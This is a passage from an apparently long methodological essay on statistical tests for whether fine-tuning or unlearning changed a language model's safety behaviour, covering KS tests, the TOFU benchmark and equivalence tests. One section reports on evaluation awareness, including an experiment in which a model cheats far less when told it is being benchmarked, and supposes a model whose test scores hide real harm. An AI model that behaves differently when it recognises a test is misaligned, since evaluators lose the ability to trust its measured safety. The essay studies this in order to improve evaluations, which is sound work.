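Even a better analysis compares only scores. A model that refuses a request and a model that answers it safely may both score near 0 for harmfulness, though a user would notice the difference at once. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Claude models had the highest refusal rates among the models tested, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), training on harmful data sharply reduced refusals under every defence tested, but a harm score that counted keywords stayed the same for one defence and fell for two others. A moderation model's score therefore became the study's main measure of content safety, with refusals reported alongside it.

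The judge can also make mistakes. If its error rates are the same for both models, a real change will usually look smaller than it is. For example, a judge that flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones shrinks any difference in harm rates by a quarter.

Errors that differ between the models are worse, and fine-tuning can cause them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) had two AI judges label the same answers. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers in a set made up mostly of outputs from lightly fine-tuned models, but on only 93.3% where fine-tuning had adjusted all of a model's weights and made its answers less fluent. Suppose fine-tuning raises the true harm rate from 5% to 8%, and the judge recognises 80% of the reference model's harmful answers but only half of the fine-tuned model's more garbled ones. The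 measured rate is then 4% for both models. Collecting more outputs would not reveal the increase, and would make the evaluator more confident that the harm rate had not changed.

A similar error occurs when the evaluator compares new scores with old ones from a different version of the judge. Zhang and Yang gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three judge models. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. If harmfulness scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would create a KS distance of about 0.12, twice the critical value for 1,000 outputs per model, even if the model under test had not changed. The shift could also hide a real increase in harm of the same size.

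The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. If a harmfulness judge failed in this way on both models' outputs, the KS distance could be at most 0.07, however much the outputs had changed. The failure may not extend from research proposals to safety, and Zhang and Yang found that the same judge could tell good from bad in code review.

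The rest of the scoring procedure can also affect the scores. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text on a maths benchmark, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. Evaluators can avoid this error by saving the old outputs and rescoring them with the same judge and rules whenever they score new ones.

### Prompts outside the test and models that recognise it

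No analysis of the scores can cover prompts that the evaluator never sent. A random sample of real traffic represents common requests, but a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Prompts written for a benchmark may not represent even common requests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* names gaps in coverage and unrepresentative prompts as two reasons test results may not match behaviour in deployment. Its method starts from de-identified real conversations with a recently deployed model and simulates how a new model would behave in them.

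A further reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

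A model can consider the possibility that it is being evaluated without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit looked for cases where internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little about how those choices differed or by how much.

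In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks where an agent meets a warning or restriction and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look less safe as well as safer. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect explanations had opposite effects.

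The other experiment, which its author calls tentative, is from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). It placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
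| Difference between the models | 23 points | 46 points |

One sentence in the prompt doubled the measured difference between two successive versions of a model. The mechanism that exaggerated a real difference here could also hide one. If fine-tuning made a model both more harmful in ordinary use and better at recognising tests, its evaluation scores could match the reference model's exactly.

### A narrower claim

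An evaluator could fairly reply that nobody expects a test of harmfulness scores to cover everything a model might do. For some purposes, comparing the overall scores is the right check. A company may want to know whether an update will increase the total number of harmful answers its users receive. If its prompts are a random sample of its own traffic and the judge is reliable, changes that cancel out leave that total the same. The company would still want to know if the harm had moved from people asking about weapons to people in distress, but it can test for that separately.

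The claim then has to match what was tested. "Fine-tuning left the model's behaviour unchanged" could become "On these 1,000 prompts, with one answer per model and the same version of the same judge, we did not detect a difference in the overall distribution of harmfulness scores." A regulator who reads the longer sentence can ask whether any of the prompts came from children, or whether the judge can read the languages the model's users write in.

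## A benchmark that treats a high KS p-value as success

The clearest documented case of treating a high KS p-value as evidence that two models behave the same comes from research on machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget some of its training data. For example, someone might ask a company to remove their personal details from a model, and retraining it from scratch without those details would cost too much. After unlearning, the model should behave like one that never saw the data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark for this task that measures success with a KS p-value.

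Here the fine-tuned model has been through unlearning, and the reference model was trained without the data to be unlearned. The benchmark treats a high p-value as showing that the two are alike. This claim differs slightly from "fine-tuning changed nothing", but it rests on the same inference from a non-significant result.

### How the benchmark measures forgetting

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors don't exist, no model can have learned about them elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The questions about those authors are the forget set. As a reference, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of each base model on only the pairs about the remaining authors.

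Each question gets a score called the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong answers and a right one. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. The score is

truth ratio = (average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length)

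where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and length is the answer's number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording.

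Suppose a model that retains facts about Montenegro assigns the correct paraphrase a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong answers 0.3 on average. Its truth ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A model never trained on those facts is unlikely to favour historical fiction over romance, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

Maini and colleagues then run a KS test on the two models' truth ratios for the forget set and call the p-value "forget quality". They take a high value as a sign of strong forgetting and describe the p-value as "a measure of the confidence that the distributions" of truth ratios from the two models are the same. This is the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that there is no difference. Forget quality also depends on the number of questions, which is unrelated to how much the model has forgotten.

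### One distance on three forget sets

Both models answer the same questions, so the two samples have the same size, n. For all but very small gaps, the large-sample formula for the p-value then reduces to

p ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

Because n is in the exponent, the same D gives very different p-values on the three forget sets.

| Authors to forget | Questions (n) | Critical value of D | p-value if D = 0.15 | Questions on which the models can differ without any risk of rejection |
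|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 12 (30%) |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 27 (13.5%) |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 38 (9.5%) |

An observed D of 0.15 passes easily on the smallest set and fails clearly on the largest. Similarly, if the true KS distance is 0.15, the test would reject at least about 93% of the time with 400 independent scores from each model. With 40 from each, it usually wouldn't reject, because the critical value is twice the true distance.

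The last column follows from the fact that changing one score moves a staircase by at most 1/n. If an unlearned model has the same truth ratios as the reference on 28 of 40 questions, D cannot exceed 12/40, or 0.30, whatever the other 12 truth ratios are. The exact p-value for that gap is 0.054, so the model could remember those 12 facts perfectly and still pass.

Low power is the main problem here. Bias is a lesser worry, because the two samples are the same size.

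The 40 questions are also not 40 independent observations, because they concern only two authors. A model that retains information about one author will probably show it on many of that author's 20 questions. If results for the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the 40 questions carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. For judging whether a method works on authors in general, the sample size is two. Both models also answer the same questions, and the test ignores this pairing, which tends to make unlearning look more successful than it was.

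Maini and colleagues also ran checks on models that had not been through unlearning, and the results show the effect of sample size in real data. They compared the Llama reference models with a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors and with the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of them. The table gives the p-values and the D each implies.

| Authors in the forget set | Model fine-tuned on all authors | Original model |
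|---|---|---|
| 2 | p = 0.0005 (D = 0.45) | p = 0.165 (D = 0.25) |
| 10 | p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (D = 0.41) | p = 0.030 (D = 0.145) |
| 20 | p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (D = 0.38) | p = 0.003 (D = 0.147) |

(The p-values in the last row fit samples of 300 questions rather than the full 400.)

The model in the middle column has forgotten nothing in any row. Its distance D from the reference falls slightly from the smallest set to the largest, while its p-value falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude. On the smallest set, an unlearning method only has to reduce D from 0.45 to 0.30 to pass.

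The result for the original model is even odder. Maini and colleagues expected high p-values, because neither this model nor the reference was trained on the forgotten authors, and they write that the test cannot distinguish the two models. At the 5% level, though, the test rejects equality on the two larger sets and fails to reject it only on the smallest, where D was largest. The models probably do differ, since only the reference model was trained to answer questions about invented authors.

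In another example, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the same 90% of the data and compared their truth ratios on it. They present the p-value of 0.90 as evidence that models trained on the same data have similar truth ratios. That may well be right, but the similarity doesn't extend to what the models write. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces in order. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, Llama scored 0.98 on this measure and Phi scored 0.87.

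### What a low p-value and a utility score add

Maini and colleagues' main conclusion is that all four unlearning methods they tested were weak, and it doesn't depend on treating a high p-value as evidence that two models behave the same. On the smallest forget set, every method's p-value stayed below 0.05, and doubling the amount of unlearning for Phi didn't help. A low p-value is sound evidence of a difference, and it is more convincing here because shared questions and small samples both make low p-values less likely.

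They also had reasons for choosing the KS test. It can detect more than a change in the average, and it avoids the computation required by a more thorough method used in a 2023 unlearning competition. That method involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which takes too much compute for large language models.

The benchmark's paper warns that a model that writes gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives it truth ratios like those of the reference model and a high p-value. The benchmark therefore reports model utility alongside forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measures of how well the model handles everything it was supposed to keep, so a single measure near zero brings the result close to zero.

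This safeguard works for a model that has broken down completely. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B with the ten-author forget set. Two of them, RMU and IdkDPO, had almost the same average forget quality, 0.532 and 0.535, so the p-values alone would have made them look equally good. But the RMU model's utility was 0.000, compared with 0.545 for IdkDPO.

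The utility score can't reveal a breakdown that occurs only on the forgotten questions, because none of its nine measures includes them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* tested GRUN, a method designed to intervene only when a question concerns the forgotten data. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one version of GRUN kept utility at 0.67, the same as before unlearning, and got a p-value of 0.58 on the 40-question set. But a classifier that detects gibberish gave the model's answers to those 40 questions an average 7% probability of being clean text, compared with 92% for the reference model's answers.

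### Later uses of forget quality

Some later papers treat a p-value above a threshold as success. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) take p ≥ 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting and define the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution. They argue that the threshold suits a dataset of 4,000 instances because it avoids too much sensitivity to minor shifts. But the test uses only the forget set, and 4,000 is the size of the whole dataset. The critical value would be 0.03 for two samples of 4,000, but it is 0.14 for a forget set of 200 questions about ten authors, so the test is much less sensitive than their argument suggests. Their method also has a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the model can reveal about the forgotten data, so it doesn't depend entirely on this test.

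Other papers rank methods by p-value, as if 0.9 were closer to perfect forgetting than 0.5. If an unlearned model and its reference had identical distributions, and the samples were independent, the p-value would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and would average about 0.5 over many trials. The best method in the comparison by Block and colleagues averaged 0.914 over five trials with the ten-author set. Perfect forgetting alone would not explain such a high average. Shared questions probably contributed, and so may their choice of settings for each method, which prioritized forget quality. Selecting settings for a high p-value makes it even harder to interpret as a test result.

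For a fixed number of questions, a higher p-value means a smaller D, so the ranking isn't meaningless, but on the smallest set a difference of a few questions decides it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports results for 15 versions of existing methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the 40-question set, with only four different p-values among them, from 0.003 to 0.029. With 40 questions, D can only move in steps of 0.025, and these p-values correspond to gaps of 0.40, 0.375, 0.35 and 0.325. The best and worst of the 15 are three questions apart, and each question roughly doubles or halves the p-value.

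That paper, first posted in May 2026, also acknowledges that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is rather than how large it is, and the results for its own method illustrate this.

| Llama model | p-value with 40 questions | p-value with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.0014 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.0043 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.0093 |

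All three models pass the benchmark's threshold of 0.05 on the first set and fail it on the second. For the smallest model, the p-values imply that D was 0.15 with 40 questions and 0.19 with 200. D grew a little, but even a D of 0.20 would have given a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions, so the model failed on the second set mainly because that set has more questions. The paper notes that the larger sample gives the test more power, which lowers the p-values of every method.

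### The choice of reference answer

Forget quality can also change when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn the two-author set with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answers less probable. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so that 0 is the best possible value. Unlearning improved it from −20.73 to −5.03. But when they calculated the truth ratio with the original correct answers in place of the paraphrases, it dropped to −31.05. (They say the logarithms are base 10, but 40 scores per model can't give a value below −22.7 in base 10, so they may be natural logarithms.)

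The low value better reflected what the model would write. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the unlearned model still repeated its training data word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. A log p-value of −5.03 is below the 0.05 threshold whether the logarithm is natural or base 10, so the benchmark would not have counted this model as a success. But a researcher using the score to track progress would have seen a large improvement, even though the model could still recite what it was supposed to have forgotten.

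Cho and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need fixed answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from each model and calculates how much less probable they are, on average, under the other model. The result is 0 if the two models produce every answer with the same probability, and it has no upper limit. By this measure, many models were further from the reference after unlearning than before, even though their forget quality had improved.

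*OpenUnlearning* (2025), which shares three authors with the original benchmark, tests the metrics themselves. It uses 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and measures how well each of 12 metrics separates the two groups. This shows whether a metric detects the knowledge when a model has it. A second check tests whether a metric stays stable when someone compresses the model or retrains it on some of the forgotten data. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) cites this work as showing that no single metric passes both checks. It still gives the usual interpretation of forget quality, that a higher value means a model more closely resembles one that never saw the data. It adds that such metrics use only ordinary questions, so they don't show whether a cleverly worded prompt could still recover the information.

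A few unlearning papers have begun to avoid the problem by testing for equivalence. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that a test for a difference can fail to reject even when two methods are not equivalent, so it uses an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. It says such tests seem to be absent from the unlearning literature, but *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) had used them a month earlier to compare unlearned language models with a baseline, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

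### Harm and refusal scores

There seems to be no equally clear published case of a safety evaluation that ran a KS test on harm or refusal scores, got a non-significant result and reported the model as unchanged. Studies of how fine-tuning affects safety often use other methods. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with their base models using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired scores. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) estimates the difference in average toxicity and its uncertainty instead of testing for significance, partly because evaluators can generate so many outputs that even tiny differences become significant. With only 40 questions about two authors, the risk is instead that even a large difference may not reach significance.

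The same inference does occur with other tests in work closer to safety, as in the t-tests of factuality in *Layer of Truth*.

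## Tests that can support a claim of no important change

To support a claim that nothing important changed, an evaluator has to turn the hypotheses round. The KS test looks for evidence that the two score distributions differ. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least the margin (the smallest difference that would matter) and looks for evidence that they are closer than that:

- Null hypothesis: the distance between the distributions is at least the margin.
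- Alternative hypothesis: the distance is less than the margin.

In an equivalence test, the significance level limits the error that matters most for safety. If two models differ by the margin or more, an evaluator testing at the 5% level will wrongly conclude that they are similar at most 5% of the time. With too few outputs, the test has low power and will usually fail to reject, so the evaluator can't claim similarity. In a KS test, low power makes a "no change" conclusion more likely.

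*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) traces equivalence tests to pharmacology, where researchers wanted to know whether cheaper new drugs worked as well as existing ones.

### An upper bound on the KS distance

An evaluator can test for equivalence by computing an upper confidence bound on the KS distance. If the bound is below the equivalence margin, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis of an important difference.

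The bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It states that the staircase from n independent scores strays more than ε from its own distribution's curve, anywhere on the scale, with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to α/2 for each model gives an allowance for each sample. The rest is a matter of adding up gaps:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, each staircase is within its allowance of its true curve.
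2. At any score, we can get from one true curve to the other in three steps: from the first curve to its staircase, across to the other staircase, and from there to the second curve.
3. The middle step is never larger than D, and the other two are no larger than the allowances.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α,

true KS distance ≤ D + √(ln(4/α)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/α)/(2m))

With 1,000 scores from each model and α = 5%, each allowance is 0.047. If D is 0.02, the bound is about 0.114. The evaluator who found a D of 0.04 and wrote "no change in harmfulness" gets a bound of 0.134, so the distributions could still differ by 13 percentage points at some score.

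Certifying a margin of 0.05 with the same D of 0.02 takes about 9,740 scores from each model. At that sample size, the KS test's critical value is slightly below 0.02, so the test also rejects equality, with a p-value of 0.04. The results don't conflict, because the two distributions differ, but by less than 0.05.

The 5% limit on false certificates applies to every pair of distributions, including those against which the KS test is biased. The company described earlier kept 100 scores from a retired reference model and has 100,000 from a replacement whose scores are more spread out. The KS test misses that change more than 95% of the time. But with only 100 reference scores, the company can't certify a margin of 0.05 or 0.10, because the allowances for samples of these sizes add up to 0.153 and the bound can't fall below that even if D is 0.

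The DKW inequality holds when many scores are tied. The bound is also valid when both models answer the same prompts, because it applies the inequality to each sample separately. But the scores within each sample must be independent, so ten answers to one prompt can't count as ten scores.

The bound also removes the perverse incentive that Hoenig and Heisey found in Cohen's procedure, because a larger evaluation now supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose again that a KS distance below 0.08 is harmless and the true distance is 0.01. With 1,000 outputs per model, D will usually be around 0.04 and the bound around 0.13, which is too high to show that the change is harmless. With 100,000 per model, the bound will be about 0.02, and the evaluator can report that the change is within the margin.

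For this purpose, the DKW bound is more cautious than it has to be. It controls errors along both curves, but the KS distance depends only on the score where the true curves are furthest apart. Nobody knows which score that is, but it is fixed, and D is at least as large as the sample gap there. D can therefore fall well short of the true distance only if the sample gap at that one score does. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

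true KS distance ≤ D + √(ln(1/α) × (1/n + 1/m) / 2)

For two independent samples of 1,000, this adds 0.055 to D instead of 0.094. If both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, it adds 0.077. The DKW version has the advantage of bounding the gap at every score at once, so readers can check any threshold afterwards.

The table gives the number of outputs needed from each model for an 80% chance of certifying each margin if nothing has changed.

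| Margin for the KS distance | Outputs per model, DKW bound | Outputs per model, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,010 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 8,020 | 4,220 |
| 0.02 | 50,100 | 26,400 |
| 0.01 | 200,500 | 105,500 |

### A separate limit on harmful outputs

With a certified margin of 0.05, fine-tuning could have made 5% of the outputs extremely harmful, because replacing 5% of the outputs can't move the KS distance by more than 0.05. A smaller margin would reduce that share, but certifying a KS distance below 0.001 would take about 20 million outputs per model with the DKW bound.

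Counting harmful outputs requires a much smaller sample. If a model's true harm rate is h, the chance of finding no harmful outputs among 1,000 independent ones is (1 − h)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when h is 0.3%, so an evaluator who finds none has a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate. When no outputs are harmful, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 outputs. If one of 1,000 outputs is harmful, the bound rises to about 0.5%, and if ten are harmful, it rises to about 1.7%.

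This bound applies only to harmful outputs the judge can recognise. If the judge flags 80% of harmful outputs, finding none in 1,000 limits the true rate to about 0.37%. Even a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful answers a day from a model that gives a million.

Before claiming that there was no important change, the evaluator can require one test to show that the KS distance is below 0.05 and another to show that the harm rate is below 0.3%. Each test can use the full 5% level. If the joint claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the test of that part wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. By contrast, two tests that look for a change each need a stricter level.

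### Two one-sided tests

Evaluators are often interested in an average score or a harm rate rather than a whole distribution. The usual equivalence test for these is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The null hypothesis of one test is that the quantity rose by at least the margin, and that of the other is that it fell by at least the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the difference is within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the true difference can be beyond only one of the two limits, so only one of the tests can wrongly reject.

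In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the number of harmful answers rose from 82 to 100, with 30 prompts going from safe to harmful and 12 going the other way. This is a rise of 1.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 0.7 to 2.9 points. The two models' harm rates are equivalent within three points but not within two, and McNemar's test also found the rise significant. If only an increase would matter, the evaluator needs just the upper test and can claim that the harm rate rose by less than 2.9 points.

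Significant and equivalent results have turned up in a large safety evaluation. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models' answers to safety benchmarks when users called the models directly and when a scaffold, a program that adds steps around the model, sat in between. The analysis covered 60,112 scored answers, with a margin of two percentage points registered before data collection. There were three scaffolds:

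- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits the question into sub-questions and combines the answers

Across all the benchmarks, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Both drops were statistically significant, but they also counted as equivalent to no change because their 90% intervals, −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, fell within the two-point margin. A significance test alone would have made them look like safety problems. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points.

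Testing the four benchmarks separately gave 12 comparisons, of which only four passed the equivalence test. One that failed shows why a non-significant result isn't enough. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give users the opinion they seem to want, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, with a corrected p-value of 1.0. Many evaluators would have reported no effect, but Claude Opus 4.6 had become 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 18.8 points less so.

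An equivalence test on an average can also pass when individual models change in opposite directions. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall, but it lowered the safety of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each and raised that of Llama 4 by 3.8. The result also depends on the question format. Gringras found that switching the same items from multiple choice to open-ended answers, with the change in scoring this requires, moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on some benchmarks. Equivalence within two points in one format may therefore be weak evidence of equivalence in the other.

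With enough data, an equivalence test can use a very small margin. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports ranked the altered run higher 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An equivalence test bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. To check that the method could detect this ability, Ferrara also tested a model trained to report such alterations, and it got all 200 test runs right.

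Even so, the bound covers only the report Ferrara tested. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an alteration, and ranking altered and unaltered runs by that confidence gave the right order 65% of the time.

### How many items a claim needs

When both models answer the same items, the sample size for TOST depends mainly on churn, the share of items on which their results differ. Singh gives the planning formula

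items needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)²

where 1.645 sets the 5% level for each test and 0.842 is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero.

The formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of rejecting, but TOST requires both to reject. If the true difference is zero, both reject only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the number of items by about 39%. The table applies both versions to a margin of two percentage points, using the median churn that Singh found in published comparisons of compressed models with their originals.

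| Benchmark | Median churn | Items by Singh's formula | Items for 80% power | Singh's figure if the analysis ignores pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 7,727 |
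| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU, but it needs about a third as many items because the compressed models' results changed on a smaller share of them. Difficulty is therefore a poor guide to sample size. These churn rates come from compressed models, so a safety evaluator would need a pilot run to measure churn after fine-tuning. The item counts also assume a true difference of zero, and the number of items needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

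A harm rate needs a tighter margin than two points. If both models give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, churn can't exceed 2%, so a test with a two-point margin needs few prompts. But that margin would allow the harm rate to triple, from 1% to 3%. A half-point margin would need up to about 6,900 prompts, because halving the margin quadruples the number required.

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The sample began with 17 claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, but Singh excluded one because the recorded quotation didn't appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 was based on a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six included a number measured after the evaluation. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks behind it, and five came with too little information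 for a reader to check them numerically.

When Singh applied a two-point margin to the 11 claims with enough information, only one had too few items by the original formula. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. In most cases the researchers may have had enough data for an equivalence test, but they never specified what they were testing for.

The evidence in the wider public record was weaker. Among 1,398 comparisons of older community-made models, 4.9% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69.2% did neither. Among 309 newer comparisons from one vendor, 17.2% passed, 6.1% showed a significant difference, and 77.7% did neither. Treating every non-significant result as "unchanged" would apply that label to hundreds of comparisons that were too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

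Singh proposes that anyone claiming no important change should state a margin, report a paired equivalence test at that margin, give churn beside the net change, compare the sample size with the size required, and release the item-by-item results. An evaluator could report a fine-tuned model's harm rate in the same way.

### Comparing whole outputs

Equivalence tests can also compare outputs without reducing each one to a single score. Liu and Gandy use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one model's outputs, plus the average similarity within the other's, minus twice the average similarity between the two models' outputs. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

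Their null hypothesis is that the distance is at least the margin, and they give two ways to test it. The first assumes that the estimated distance is normally distributed around its true value. The second adds up gaps as the DKW bound does, but estimates the allowances by repeatedly resampling the data.

In simulations at a nominal 5% level, the bell-curve version declared distributions equivalent too often when their true distance was at or near the margin. The problem was worse for small margins, which a cautious evaluator would choose, because the bell-curve approximation gets worse as the true distance approaches zero. This version also failed in a test with images of handwritten digits, where the researchers mixed 3s into a set of 1s. The resampling version kept its error rate under control throughout but had less power.

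The guarantee for the resampling version relies on a large sample. The DKW bound on the KS distance holds at any sample size, but only when each output is given a single score.

### An audit with a tolerance

The auditing test by Richter and colleagues also lets the evaluator specify how much change is acceptable. It might look like an equivalence test, but its hypotheses are the other way round:

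- Null hypothesis: the distance between the two score distributions is at most the tolerance ε.
- Alternative hypothesis: the distance is greater than ε.

The distance is defined using a neural network that turns each safety score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The network is trained to give higher numbers to the reference model's scores than to the new model's, and the distance is the largest difference between the two models' average numbers that a network of a certain kind can produce.

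The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each prompt, the network, trained only on earlier data, converts both models' scores, and the auditor multiplies the stake by

(1 + number for the reference score − number for the new score) / e^ε

If the network outputs 0.1 for the reference model's score and −0.1 for the new model's, and ε is 0, the stake grows by 20%. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20, and 17 wins of 20% in a row would be enough. If the distance is within the tolerance, the stake can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

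The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary KS test in this way raises too many false alarms. Richter and colleagues repeated both tests on growing samples of up to 4,000 scores, using three unchanged models. The KS test raised a false alarm in 8.3% of runs for two of the models, while their own test's rates for the three were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. With 24 runs per model, 8.3% is only two false alarms, so the experiment illustrates the problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

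The main experiments used three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on unsafe answers removed their safety training, and ten versions of each model were saved along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 toxicity scores, the test detected a change in even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer scores for versions that had changed more.

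The most toxic of the five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ordinary tasks was the one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was even more toxic than a separate version trained to refuse less. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the model's sampling settings, the test detected a larger distance for all five fine-tuned models in every run of up to 4,000 scores. As the tolerance rose towards a model's estimated true distance, the detection rate fell, as it should.

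These are good results for a test that looks for change. But when the test raises no alarm, the auditor has only failed to reject the hypothesis that the distance is within tolerance. The true distance may still be larger, and the auditor may have stopped too early to detect it.

One of Richter and colleagues' comparisons has this ambiguity. They compared translations by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with those by Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. Aya averaged 0.123 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and Llama averaged 0.079. The tolerance was 0.0604, the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama's prompt. In ten runs of up to 600 samples, the test never detected a distance above that tolerance. Richter and colleagues suggest that worked examples may affect larger models more, or that Aya's smaller size may have offset its multilingual training. Either could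 be true, but the distance could also be above 0.0604 and 600 samples too few to detect it.

An evaluator can check for similarity as data arrive by using the KS bound with a stricter α. For ten planned checks, setting α to 0.5% at each keeps the overall probability of a false certificate at or below 5%. With 1,000 outputs per model, this raises the total allowance only from 0.094 to 0.116.

### Choosing the margin

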